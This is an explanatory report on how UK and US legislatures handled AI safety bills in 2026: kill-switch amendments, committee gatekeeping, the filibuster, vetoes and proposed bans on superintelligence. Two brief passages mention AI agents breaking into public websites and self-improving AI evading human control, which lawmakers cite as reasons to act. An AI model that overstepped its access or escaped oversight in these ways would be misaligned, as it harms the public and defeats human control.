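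ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* claimed that the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence. The phrase it quotes comes from a list of subjects for a six-monthly report to Parliament, so it would have determined what officials had to report on without restricting what companies could build. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also suggested that the power would help if somebody were developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The wording makes this doubtful, because the emergency had to involve an AI system already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model that escaped its developer's control during training, before any outsider could use it, would apparently not have counted.

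Eleven other MPs had signed by early June 2026. Seven were Labour, two were Conservatives (the former science minister George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne), and the others were Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. Labour had suspended three of its signers, John McDonnell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan, for rebelling in 2024 or 2025 and later readmitted them. These three probably did not expect promotion. Newer Labour MPs with no such record, including Chris Bloore and Samantha Niblett, also signed.

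MPs debated the clause at report stage on 16 June, together with 18 other new clauses and a batch of smaller amendments, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026) records two more Labour MPs speaking for it. Melanie Ward argued that Britain had no way to switch off a dangerous system, that the equipment would cost very little compared with a major cyber-attack, and that even the Trump administration had just restricted foreign access to two of the AI company Anthropic's models on security grounds. She asked how ministers would get such powers if they did not accept the clause. Luke Myer endorsed last-resort powers over data centres but ended by supporting the bill as it stood.

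The House did not vote on Sobel's clause. When many amendments share one debate, MPs vote on only a few of them, and backbenchers often table amendments only to get a response from the minister. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the day's three votes. MPs rejected a Liberal Democrat clause on reliance on foreign technology by 255 to 77, a Conservative clause on hostile states by 258 to 151, and an amendment from the Conservative Sir Iain Duncan Smith on sharing data with countries that lack fair trials by 246 to 162. Sobel's clause would very probably have lost too. Because there was no vote, his Labour supporters did not have to choose between voting for the clause and following the whips.

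Four months later ministers took up a small part of what Sobel had wanted. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government was considering changes to the bill to deal with AI-driven cyber-attacks and loss of control. His examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that run across several organisations, and learning from AI incidents. Sobel's clause had required incident reporting only before a data centre could reopen after a shutdown. Narayan did not mention a power to order a shutdown, but he announced work on how government should respond when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, cause serious harm, and he wanted officials to be able to "contain the risks". The bill already lets ministers give directions in the interests of national security, so they may think they have enough power.

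### What the Lords can insist on

The bill was in the Lords by July, so peers had a chance to do what MPs had not. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign on AI and copyright, had proposed an amendment by 21 August. It would let Ofcom, the communications regulator, bring a data centre of any size under the rules if an incident there would seriously damage the economy or daily life. A grand committee cannot vote, and one objection can stop an amendment there, so peers settle contested points at a later stage.

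If the Lords did add a shutdown power, the bill would go back to the Commons, where the government could use its majority to remove the power. Peers could then insist on their amendment, offer a compromise or give way. If both Houses insisted on their own wording and neither offered an alternative, the whole bill would normally fall. Peers very rarely let that happen because they are unelected, and on a cyber-security bill they would also take the blame for leaving hospitals and power stations less protected.

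The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 limit how long the Lords can block a bill, because they let the Commons overrule the Lords by passing it in two successive sessions. The Acts apply only to bills that began in the Commons, and at least a year must pass between a bill's second reading there in the first session and its final approval there in the second. The wait is only a month for bills purely about tax or public spending. The Commons has used the Acts just seven times, most recently to ban hunting with dogs in 2004, but ministers and peers know that it can use them.

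The Parliament Acts give the Lords no way to pass a law over the objections of the Commons, so even a unanimous House of Lords could not ban superintelligence. Peers can delay ministers, which matters most when ministers need a bill soon or the session is about to end. Kidron's fight over copyright in 2025 shows roughly what such delay can achieve. Peers lost on disclosure, but the government accepted a legal duty to publish a report on AI and copyright, and a minister conceded to the Lords in July 2026 that the government's earlier proposals had not won the support of artists, technology companies or peers (Westminster Brief).

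Two customs further limit the Lords' influence. The Commons can reject a Lords amendment because it would cost public money, and peers then do not send the same amendment back. Under the Salisbury convention, which dates from 1945, the Lords do not vote down the principle of a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. That convention would have protected an AI bill from hostile peers if ministers had introduced one.

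### Two committees ask for a law

Parliament's select committees each examine the work of a department or a subject such as human rights. They can call for witnesses and documents, and ministers nearly always attend, although committees cannot order them to. The government normally replies to committee reports within two months, but it does not have to act on them, and a committee cannot introduce a bill or make the House vote on one.

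The Joint Committee on Human Rights reported on 14 September 2026, six days after its chair, Alex Sobel, introduced his superintelligence bill. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), British regulators have no power to test an AI system before release or to stop a release they think too dangerous. The committee wanted an AI bill that would sort systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. Developers of high-risk systems would need approval in advance, and the law would forbid some uses, possibly including techniques that influence people without their noticing. A new oversight body could set codes of practice and punish companies that broke the rules. These proposals go well beyond Sobel's bill on ordinary AI, but the committee's main recommendations do not include the ban in his bill, which suggests that the cross-party group was not ready to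 go that far.

Ministers did not take up the idea in the weeks that followed. The Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith, who had signed the letter to Burnham, asked what the government was discussing with other countries about superintelligence. In a written answer on 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield said that existing regulators would continue to regulate most AI at the point of use.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was meanwhile running a longer inquiry under the Labour MP Liam Byrne. Its members put 43 questions to Narayan and two other ministers in one session on 8 July (Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026)). In September Byrne wrote to ask about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that he had only published an article in The Times, not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter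 on the subject, and that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A committee can get a minister to put a position in writing this way, even if it is rather vague.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law on AI safety. One is the lack of any power to restrict or halt the deployment of a dangerous model. Sobel had wanted a similar power in June, and Bloore, who signed Sobel's clause, sits on the committee. Other gaps concern access to models before release, independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal use, compulsory incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers.

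The committee's argument rests largely on the position of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release and cannot make a company act when they disagree about how dangerous a model is. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, worried that a later government could close the institute overnight. He had already tried to establish it in law through a private member's bill, but his name was not drawn in the Lords' ballot.

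Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, so ministers cannot dismiss the report as an opposition attack. Their formal reply is not due until January 2027, but Byrne already sees some effect. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) told the prime minister that the international principles Burnham announced on 30 November echoed the committee's report. Burnham credited a letter from the AI Security Institute and talks with AI companies and other leaders. Advice from officials and alarm among the companies may have influenced him more than MPs did.

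### The debate of 19 November

The day after the committee's report, Ben Lake led a debate in the Commons chamber on the risks of advanced AI. The Backbench Business Committee had given him time on a day set aside for backbenchers. That morning, Davies (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems, limits on the development of superintelligence, and British leadership on an international agreement during the G20 presidency.

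Lake called the November debate the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Iqbal Mohamed's debate in December 2025 was in Westminster Hall, so it doesn't contradict him. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced that Lake would lead a Commons debate on the evening of 26 October. That debate was most likely postponed, since Lake is unlikely to have called November's the first if he had led one three weeks earlier.

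Such debates usually take place on a "has considered" motion like Mohamed's, which MPs approve without a vote. Lake's debate did not change the law, and at the start of December the government had still not announced an AI bill.

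## Committee gatekeeping in the US Congress

The majority party in each chamber of Congress controls the timetable, rather than ministers, through its leaders and the committee chairs it chooses. Republicans held both chambers in 2025 and 2026, so an AI bill in those years normally needed a Republican chair or leader to take it up.

Gatekeeping means stopping a proposal by never bringing it to a vote. When members vote a proposal down, a majority has chosen existing law over it. Gatekeeping keeps existing law in place without that choice, even if most members would have voted to change it.

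A bill can also die in committee from neglect rather than gatekeeping, as when its sponsor introduces it for publicity and never pushes for a hearing. In both cases, the official record contains only a referral, so a count of dead bills can't show how many a chair blocked.

### From referral to the floor

The Speaker of the House and the Senate's presiding officer refer new bills to committees, relying on their chamber's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official who matches each bill's subject to the committees' written responsibilities. The Senate usually sends a bill to one committee, while the House often sends it to several, each of which can hold it up. Sponsors sometimes word a bill so that it will go to a committee with a sympathetic chair.

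In the Senate, many bills on AI companies go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Ted Cruz of Texas chaired in 2025 and 2026. The committee covers interstate commerce and technology policy and oversees agencies such as the consumer regulator, according to *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

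A committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing or a markup. Members question witnesses in public at a hearing, but they can amend the bill and vote on whether to send it on only at a markup. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI in June 2026, Elizabeth Warren and other members called for a markup of a bipartisan bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). As ranking member, the minority party's leader on the committee, Warren could ask for a markup but not schedule one.

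In both chambers, a majority of a committee's members can force a meeting that the chair refuses to call. They rarely do, because some of the chair's own party would have to join them, and those members need the chair's goodwill for their own bills.

If a majority of the committee approves the bill, the committee reports it, which means sending it back to the full chamber. The bill joins a list of measures ready for debate, and the majority party's leaders choose which of them to take up. In 2024, when Democrats ran the Senate, the Commerce Committee approved a bill to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the bill was never enacted.

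Members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions in the Congress of 2023–24. Committees reported fewer than one in ten of them, by a rough count, and 274 (under 2 per cent) became law. British private members' bills have a higher success rate in most sessions. The American rate is a little misleading, because leaders fold the text of many small bills into a few large ones, and some sponsors never expected their bills to pass.

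### Why a chair might sit on a bill

Suppose senators could rate AI rules by strictness, from 0 for no rules to 10 for a ban on superintelligence. Existing law is at 1. The median senator, who has as many colleagues on the stricter side as on the laxer side, wants 5, and the committee chair wants 2. If the chair lets a bill out of committee, the other senators will amend it to 5, which is three points from what the chair wants. Existing law is one point away, so the chair keeps the bill in committee despite wanting slightly stricter rules. A chair can therefore sincerely say that AI needs some guardrails without ever holding a markup on a bill to create them.

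The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins apply this reasoning to whole parties. In their theory, the majority party works like a cartel. Its members share a reputation with voters, so they choose committee chairs who will keep bills that most of the party opposes off the floor. A bill can then fail even if the minority party and a few members of the majority have enough votes to pass it. For AI, the theory predicts that Republican chairs would hold back bills that most Republicans disliked, and that a change of party control would release some of them. If the typical Democrat wants 8, a bill that ends up at 5 is much better than existing law at 1, so a Democratic chair would let it out of committee. Democratic chairs would hold back bills that most Democrats opposed.

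Keith Krehbiel, another political scientist, thinks committees have much less independent power. He argues that a chamber sets them up so that some members will specialise and tell the rest what a bill would do. The chamber can take a bill back, so a committee cannot block it for long if a majority badly wants it. On this view, AI bills stay in committee because no majority supports any particular text, or because members are too unsure of a bill's effects to force it out. A new chair would matter only to the extent that the election had also changed what the median member wants.

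The main evidence for the cartel theory is that the House very rarely passes a bill that most of the majority party votes against, but often passes bills that most of the minority party opposes. Krehbiel replies that a party with more than half the seats, whose members mostly agree, would win most votes without blocking anything.

The situation in 2026 fits both accounts. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as divided even within their own parties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found several bipartisan safety bills but none with "a critical mass of support". Distinguishing between the accounts would require an AI bill that a majority had clearly committed to but that leaders still refused to schedule.

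Members also disagree about whether a federal law should override state laws, not only about how strict it should be. A bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would make large developers publish their safety plans, but would also override state laws on AI development for three years. The override put off some safety campaigners and Democrats who might otherwise have liked the publication requirement. When members care about both questions, a majority can want some law on AI and still not agree on any one bill.

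### Three bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI and assess dangers such as loss of human control. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Neither sponsor was a member, so they could not vote for it there or offer amendments at a markup.

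Cruz, by contrast, released a framework that same month that he called "light-touch", with a draft bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from certain federal regulations (Roll Call (2025)). The framework also aimed to prevent "burdensome" state rules. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *‘We Must Do Both’*, a summary of his remarks at two AI conferences, Cruz said that AI was coming "whether you like it or not" and that the question was which nation would win the race.

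A year after its introduction, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill had no date for a vote. Hawley said that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it". That aim is modest, and a bill with a sponsor from each party should be among the easier ones to advance. Because Cruz held no vote, there is no way to know whether the bill lacked wide support or he preferred his own plan.

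Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development had worse prospects. A bill creating an industry regulator would normally go to Commerce in the Senate and Energy and Commerce in the House, probably with other committees added. Republicans chaired all of them. Cruz wanted lighter rules. On 15 September, days after Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill, Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI". He thought companies could regulate themselves and America would lose its lead over China if it halted development. No committee took the bill up before the election.

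Sanders could not call a hearing, so he arranged a closed briefing for colleagues from both parties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the speakers were to include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Any member can hold such a briefing without a chair's permission. Senators may well change their minds at a briefing, but they cannot amend a bill there or report one to the full Senate.

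Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to bypass committees with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" controlled by the companies rather than the government. He planned to introduce it on 16 September 2026 and ask the same day for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill immediately if no senator objects. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold 2026), Kennedy said a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably for the rest of the year.

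Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which takes Paul's side, reports that he cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better first. The Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the Senate blocked the bill, but the Senate did not vote. Paul alone refused a shortcut around the usual procedure, much as a single MP can stop a backbench bill by shouting "Object" on a Friday afternoon, though Paul, unlike the MP, was publicly identified.

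Paul chaired the homeland security committee at the time, but any of the 100 senators could have made the same objection. After the objection, Kennedy could still have sought a hearing and a markup, most likely in Commerce. No committee had yet examined the bill, and a senator who had seen the text for only a few hours had some reason not to let it pass without debate.

### The talks that stalled

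The most serious Senate negotiation was over a different bill. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Cruz on a successor to an AI bill that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported on 14 September that Thune thought guardrails on frontier AI made sense. Trump, who had called fears about AI a "hoax", disagreed.

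Ted Cruz, the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Senate majority leader both favoured a bill, but it did not advance. On 15 September, Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" John Barrasso, the Republican whip, did not expect any AI bill to be ready for a vote. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, was not part of the talks. She wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

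Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill, with no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Cruz could have tried to move a bill without the Democrats, since the Senate Commerce Committee's 2025 roster lists 15 Republicans, a majority. But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Republicans had only 53 seats, so a party-line bill would probably have failed on the floor. The stalled talks look more like a failure to agree on a text than a chair keeping a popular bill from a vote. They fit Krehbiel's account better than the cartel theory, although Trump's opposition must have made Republicans less willing to compromise.

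Cruz and Klobuchar had agreed before, when they sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and orders platforms to remove them. The bill cleared Cruz's committee and the Senate within weeks in early 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it that May. In February 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed it as the only one enacted among the selected AI bills it tracks in Congress. Cruz's sponsorship as chair surely helped, but the bill also had almost no opponents in Congress.

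### Ways round a committee

Members of the House can use a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee. Once the committee has had the bill for 30 legislative days (roughly, days on which the House sits), any member can file a petition to bring it to the floor. If 218 members, a majority of the full House, sign the petition, they can force a vote after a short wait. The House publishes the signatures, so members of the majority party who sign are openly defying their leaders.

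Discharge petitions have seldom worked. House members filed more than 500 between 1931 and the early 2000s, but fewer than 50 got enough signatures, and only a handful of the bills became law. These numbers understate the petitions' effect a little, because leaders sometimes schedule a bill themselves when a petition gets close to the required 218 signatures.

Discharge petitions have succeeded more often lately. One in 2024 led to a law that raised Social Security pensions for some retired public employees. In November 2025 another forced a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. All but four of its 218 signers were Democrats. The House passed the bill by 427 to 1, and it became law within days.

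More than 200 Republicans voted for a bill even though they had not been willing to demand a vote on it. This is a good example of real gatekeeping, since leaders had held back a bill that almost the whole House would pass once it had to vote. It also shows the limit of leaders' power, because 218 members were able to force the vote.

A discharge petition on AI in 2026 would have needed almost every House Democrat and a few Republicans. But the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported in June that some House Democrats were ready to compromise while others wanted sweeping rules. Sanders and Casar also unveiled their bill too late. With weeks off for the campaign, the House was very unlikely to sit for 30 more days, and then through the waiting period, before the Congress ended.

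A senator can use the Senate's Rule XIV to bypass committee and put a bill directly on the calendar, the list that also holds bills reported by committees. The bill has its first two readings on separate days, and then someone, often a supporter of the bill, objects to any further step. Senators use this method often, but many of the bills get no further because the majority leader, by custom, decides which bills to call up from the calendar. Hawley could have tried Rule XIV, but Thune was backing a different AI bill.

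Senators can also offer a bill stalled in committee as an amendment to one that leaders feel they must pass, such as the annual defence bill. The amendment still needs a vote, which the leaders of both parties usually negotiate.

### New gavels and a new committee

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they take over the committees and their power to demand documents and testimony (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Every unfinished bill lapses that day, including the three followed here, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

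Members of both chambers had already begun to doubt that the existing committees could handle AI. In September the Democratic senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each called for a bipartisan select committee, a special panel for one subject. Luján wanted his to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Gallego wanted his to hold hearings on national security, examine the effect on workers, children and elections, and study possible safeguards (Office of Senator Gallego). House Democrats were also preparing a select committee with the power to issue subpoenas, according to IAPP.

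After the election the idea became part of the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader, for majority leader. A week later John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both men asking for a "day-one plan" on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He suggested a select committee with enough "power and resources" to keep up with the technology, and wanted the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work.

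Van Hollen responded by proposing a joint committee instead, with members from both chambers and both parties. It would hear from experts and write bipartisan legislation, while the existing committees would oversee the industry more closely (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He wanted compulsory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI evade human control. Popli (2026), in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*, reported that he also wanted to change Congress's procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies could no longer stall indefinitely.

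Schumer's office answered that he had spent months working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda so that they could "hit the ground running" in January. This approach leaves the chairs in charge. In 2023 and 2024, Schumer and three colleagues had instead held private forums on AI outside the committee system, but their roadmap returned the work to the committees, with suggestions for each (Senate AI Working Group).

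A new committee would weaken the existing gatekeepers only if the chamber let it receive and report bills, which many select and joint committees cannot do. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up a select committee on global warming, partly because John Dingell, the Democrat who chaired Energy and Commerce, was close to the car industry. Dingell compared such panels to feathers on a fish, and the new committee got no power over legislation. Replacing Dingell did more to advance climate legislation in the House. House Democrats chose a new chair after the 2008 election, and Energy and Commerce then produced a climate bill that the House passed in June 2009. The bill died in the Senate.

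Hickenlooper described his select committee as one that would "complement" the existing ones, so Commerce would probably keep its bills. The new panel could still bring together facts now scattered across a dozen committees and give senators more confidence about what a law would do. Krehbiel identifies their lack of confidence as one of the obstacles. But the panel would take months to create and staff, so senators who want a law in 2027 have some reason to prefer Schumer's plan, even if they think his record on AI is poor.

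The change of chairs probably matters more. Cantwell is in line to chair Commerce, and she has asked for independent testing under federal rules, which is almost exactly what the Hawley-Blumenthal bill offers. That bill should have a much better chance of a markup in 2027 than it had under Cruz. Kennedy's bill may do worse, since Democrats such as Ted Lieu prefer a kill switch that the government can order companies to use.

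The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose still faces difficulty. Sanders supports Van Hollen for leader, but Van Hollen's plan would ban one dangerous method of building AI, and Hickenlooper would only consider banning that method. Neither adopted the wider ban. If the cartel theory is right, Democratic chairs will hold the bill back while most Democrats oppose it, so Sanders would have to win over Democrats before he had to persuade any Republicans.

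## Floor votes, the 60-vote rule and the presidential veto

A friendlier committee chair can get an AI bill onto the list of measures ready for debate, but many bills never leave that list. To become law, a bill still needs floor time in each chamber, usually 60 votes in the Senate, passage with the same wording in both chambers, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

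### The Speaker and the majority leader

In the House, the Speaker decides which bills come to the floor. The Speaker also chooses the majority-party members of the Rules Committee, which proposes how long the House will debate a contested bill and which amendments members may offer. The House approves those terms by a simple majority before taking up the bill. The Speaker can also call up an uncontroversial bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act this way.

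The Speaker also largely controls when the House sits. In September 2026 some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Johnson had signalled the House would not act on AI before leaving for six weeks, until after the election. Staying might not have achieved much. Even Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of a major AI bill, told Kight and colleagues that he doubted extra weeks in September would be "the catalyst".

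The Senate majority leader has less control over the floor. By custom the presiding officer calls on the leader first, so the leader normally makes the motion to take up a bill, but other senators can debate that motion at length. To save time, the Senate does most of its routine work by unanimous consent. A senator who plans to object can warn the leader in advance, which senators call placing a hold. The leader then usually leaves the bill alone unless it is worth several days of floor time.

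Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent on 29 September to pass a then-unnumbered bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

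Warner had told the Senate that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. Cruz more or less agreed, and was still working on his own bill about catastrophic risk. But he thought Warner's text gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted federal standards to also address the "patchwork" of state laws. He also complained that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". The complaint was fair, since no committee had examined the bill, but Cruz chaired the committee most likely to have done so.

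### Sixty votes to end a debate

If a senator objects, the majority leader needs cloture, a vote to limit debate, to press on. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two days later. Cloture on a bill takes three-fifths of all senators (60 when no seat is vacant), so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If cloture succeeds, the Senate can still debate for up to 30 hours. The leader may need cloture once to take up the bill and again to finish it, so a contested bill can fill a week or more.

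Using debate to block a bill is called a filibuster. Opponents rarely have to give long speeches now, because the majority leader can count votes and seldom brings up a bill that has fewer than 60.

Cloture resembles the closure in the House of Commons, but the closure needs only 100 votes, less than a sixth of MPs, so its success mainly depends on whether enough supporters attend on a Friday. In the Senate, one party very rarely holds the 60 seats needed for cloture, so supporters normally have to persuade some of their opponents.

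Defenders of the 60-vote rule argue that laws last longer when both parties have accepted them. This could matter for AI, since a company planning a data centre or a foreign government weighing an agreement would want to know that American rules will survive the next election. Critics reply that 41 senators can block a bill that most of Congress wants without ever voting on it. For AI, the critics' argument seems stronger, because delay leaves existing law in place while companies train more capable models.

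A majority of senators could end the 60-vote rule for ordinary bills, as they did for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Democrats tried to bypass it for a voting rights bill in January 2022, but two of their own senators, Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, refused.

### One text and one signature

Both chambers must pass identical text. To settle differences, they can send amendments back and forth or appoint a joint conference committee, but on big bills party leaders and committee chairs often negotiate the text in private and then bring it to both chambers for a vote. An AI bill could easily fail at this stage if the House wanted to override state laws, as Obernolte's bill would, and the Senate did not.

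Once the bill reaches the White House, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign it or send it back. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned and cannot receive it back. In that case the bill dies. This is called a pocket veto, and it is mostly a risk for bills that pass at the end of a Congress.

Overriding an ordinary veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 34 senators or 146 representatives can uphold the veto. By the end of 2025, presidents had sent back roughly 1,500 bills, and Congress had overridden a little over 110 of those vetoes, about 7 per cent. Approving a treaty also takes a two-thirds vote, but under a separate rule that applies only in the Senate.

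### Where the deciding votes are

If the 100 senators are ranked from the one who wants the strictest AI rules to the one who wants the loosest, a bill to tighten the rules gains votes starting from the strict end. The pivotal senator is the one whose vote brings the bill to the number it needs, and which senator that is depends on the president.

| Step | Senate votes needed | How many more 50 senators need | House votes needed |
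|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the bill | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 1 | 218 |
| End debate | 60 | 10 | No equivalent |
| Override a veto | 67 | 17 | 290 |

The pivotal members are the 60th senator and the 218th representative if the president will sign a bill, and the 67th senator and the 290th representative if the president will veto it.

Suppose 50 senators go beyond signing a statement and firmly promise to vote for a ban on superintelligence that the president opposes. They could not pass it on their own, because the vice president would probably break the tie against it. They would need ten more senators, 60 in all, to force a final vote, and 67 in all to override a veto. An override would also take 290 votes in the House, which the senators cannot promise.

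The theory of pivotal members comes largely from Keith Krehbiel, the political scientist who doubts that committees have much power. It also predicts how strict a bill can be. On the same invented scale of strictness as before, existing law is at 1, a ban on superintelligence is at 10 and the median senator wants 5. Suppose that the 60th senator wants 3 and the 67th wants 2, and that senators support a bill only if it is closer to what they want than existing law is. The 60th senator will then help to end debate only on a bill below 5, and the 67th will vote to override a veto only of a bill below 3. The president's opposition therefore cuts the strictest possible law from nearly 5 to nearly 3. Only members who want more than 5.5 would prefer a ban at 10 to existing law, and overriding a veto of it would take 67 such members in the Senate and 290 in the House.

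The recent record suggests that the 290 House votes needed to override a veto are the harder target. Solender notes that cross-party lawmaking tends to revive around crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of the 2021–22 Congress. They passed the Senate with 69, 64 and 65 votes and the House with 228, 243 and 234. President Biden supported all three, but if he had vetoed them and no votes had changed, the House would have fallen well short of overriding him.

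Some members change sides after a veto, usually in the president's favor. In January 2026 the House tried to override Trump's veto of a bill to help pay for a Colorado water pipeline, which had passed both chambers without recorded opposition. The vote was 248 to 177, well short of two-thirds. Many Republicans who had let the bill through were unwilling to defy Trump over it. Counting an AI bill's supporters before a veto would therefore probably overstate the votes for an override.

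### Thune, Johnson and Trump in autumn 2026

In September 2026 John Thune, who controlled the Senate floor, supported some kind of AI law. Kight and colleagues reported that his bill with Amy Klobuchar would make frontier developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. Thune also urged a "light touch" and mentioned the race with China. He could have scheduled the bill at any time, but he needed the votes of at least seven Democrats to end debate, which is why the stalled talks between Cruz and Klobuchar mattered so much.

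The House was less promising. Johnson acknowledged in mid-September that "we may need to do something", but on 29 September, after a lunch at the White House with Trump and technology executives, he promised only to "continue to assess and further deliberate". Roll Call reported that he promoted the industry's statement of principles instead of describing a law.

Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That day, he and the executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". When asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

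Congress did not send Trump an AI safety bill to sign or veto, but his opposition probably still had an effect. The veto power can stop a bill without being used, because leaders seldom spend weeks of floor time on a bill that a president of their own party has dismissed. The likely result would be a veto or an embarrassing public fight.

Some Republicans went further than Trump. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing bill, citing incidents in which AI agents had broken into public websites. On the day of the White House lunch, Hawley also called in The Washington Post for mandatory testing of models before release. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, wanted the Senate to work on AI after the election, or sooner if there was a catastrophe.

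In early November Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible. Trump could still sign a mild law, but a pause or a ban looks out of reach while he is president.

After their election victories that month, Democrats will choose the Speaker and the Senate majority leader from January, so Johnson and Thune will no longer control the timetable. But Democrats will still be short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the 67 needed to override a veto. Starting from 47 seats, they would have had to gain 13 to reach 60 and 20 to reach 67, and Republicans were defending only a little over 20. Abolishing the filibuster would remove the 60-vote requirement but not the veto. Until January 2029, a federal limit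 on AI will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

### The 99–1 vote

The Senate's one lopsided recorded vote on AI regulation concerned state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove its own version of the clause.

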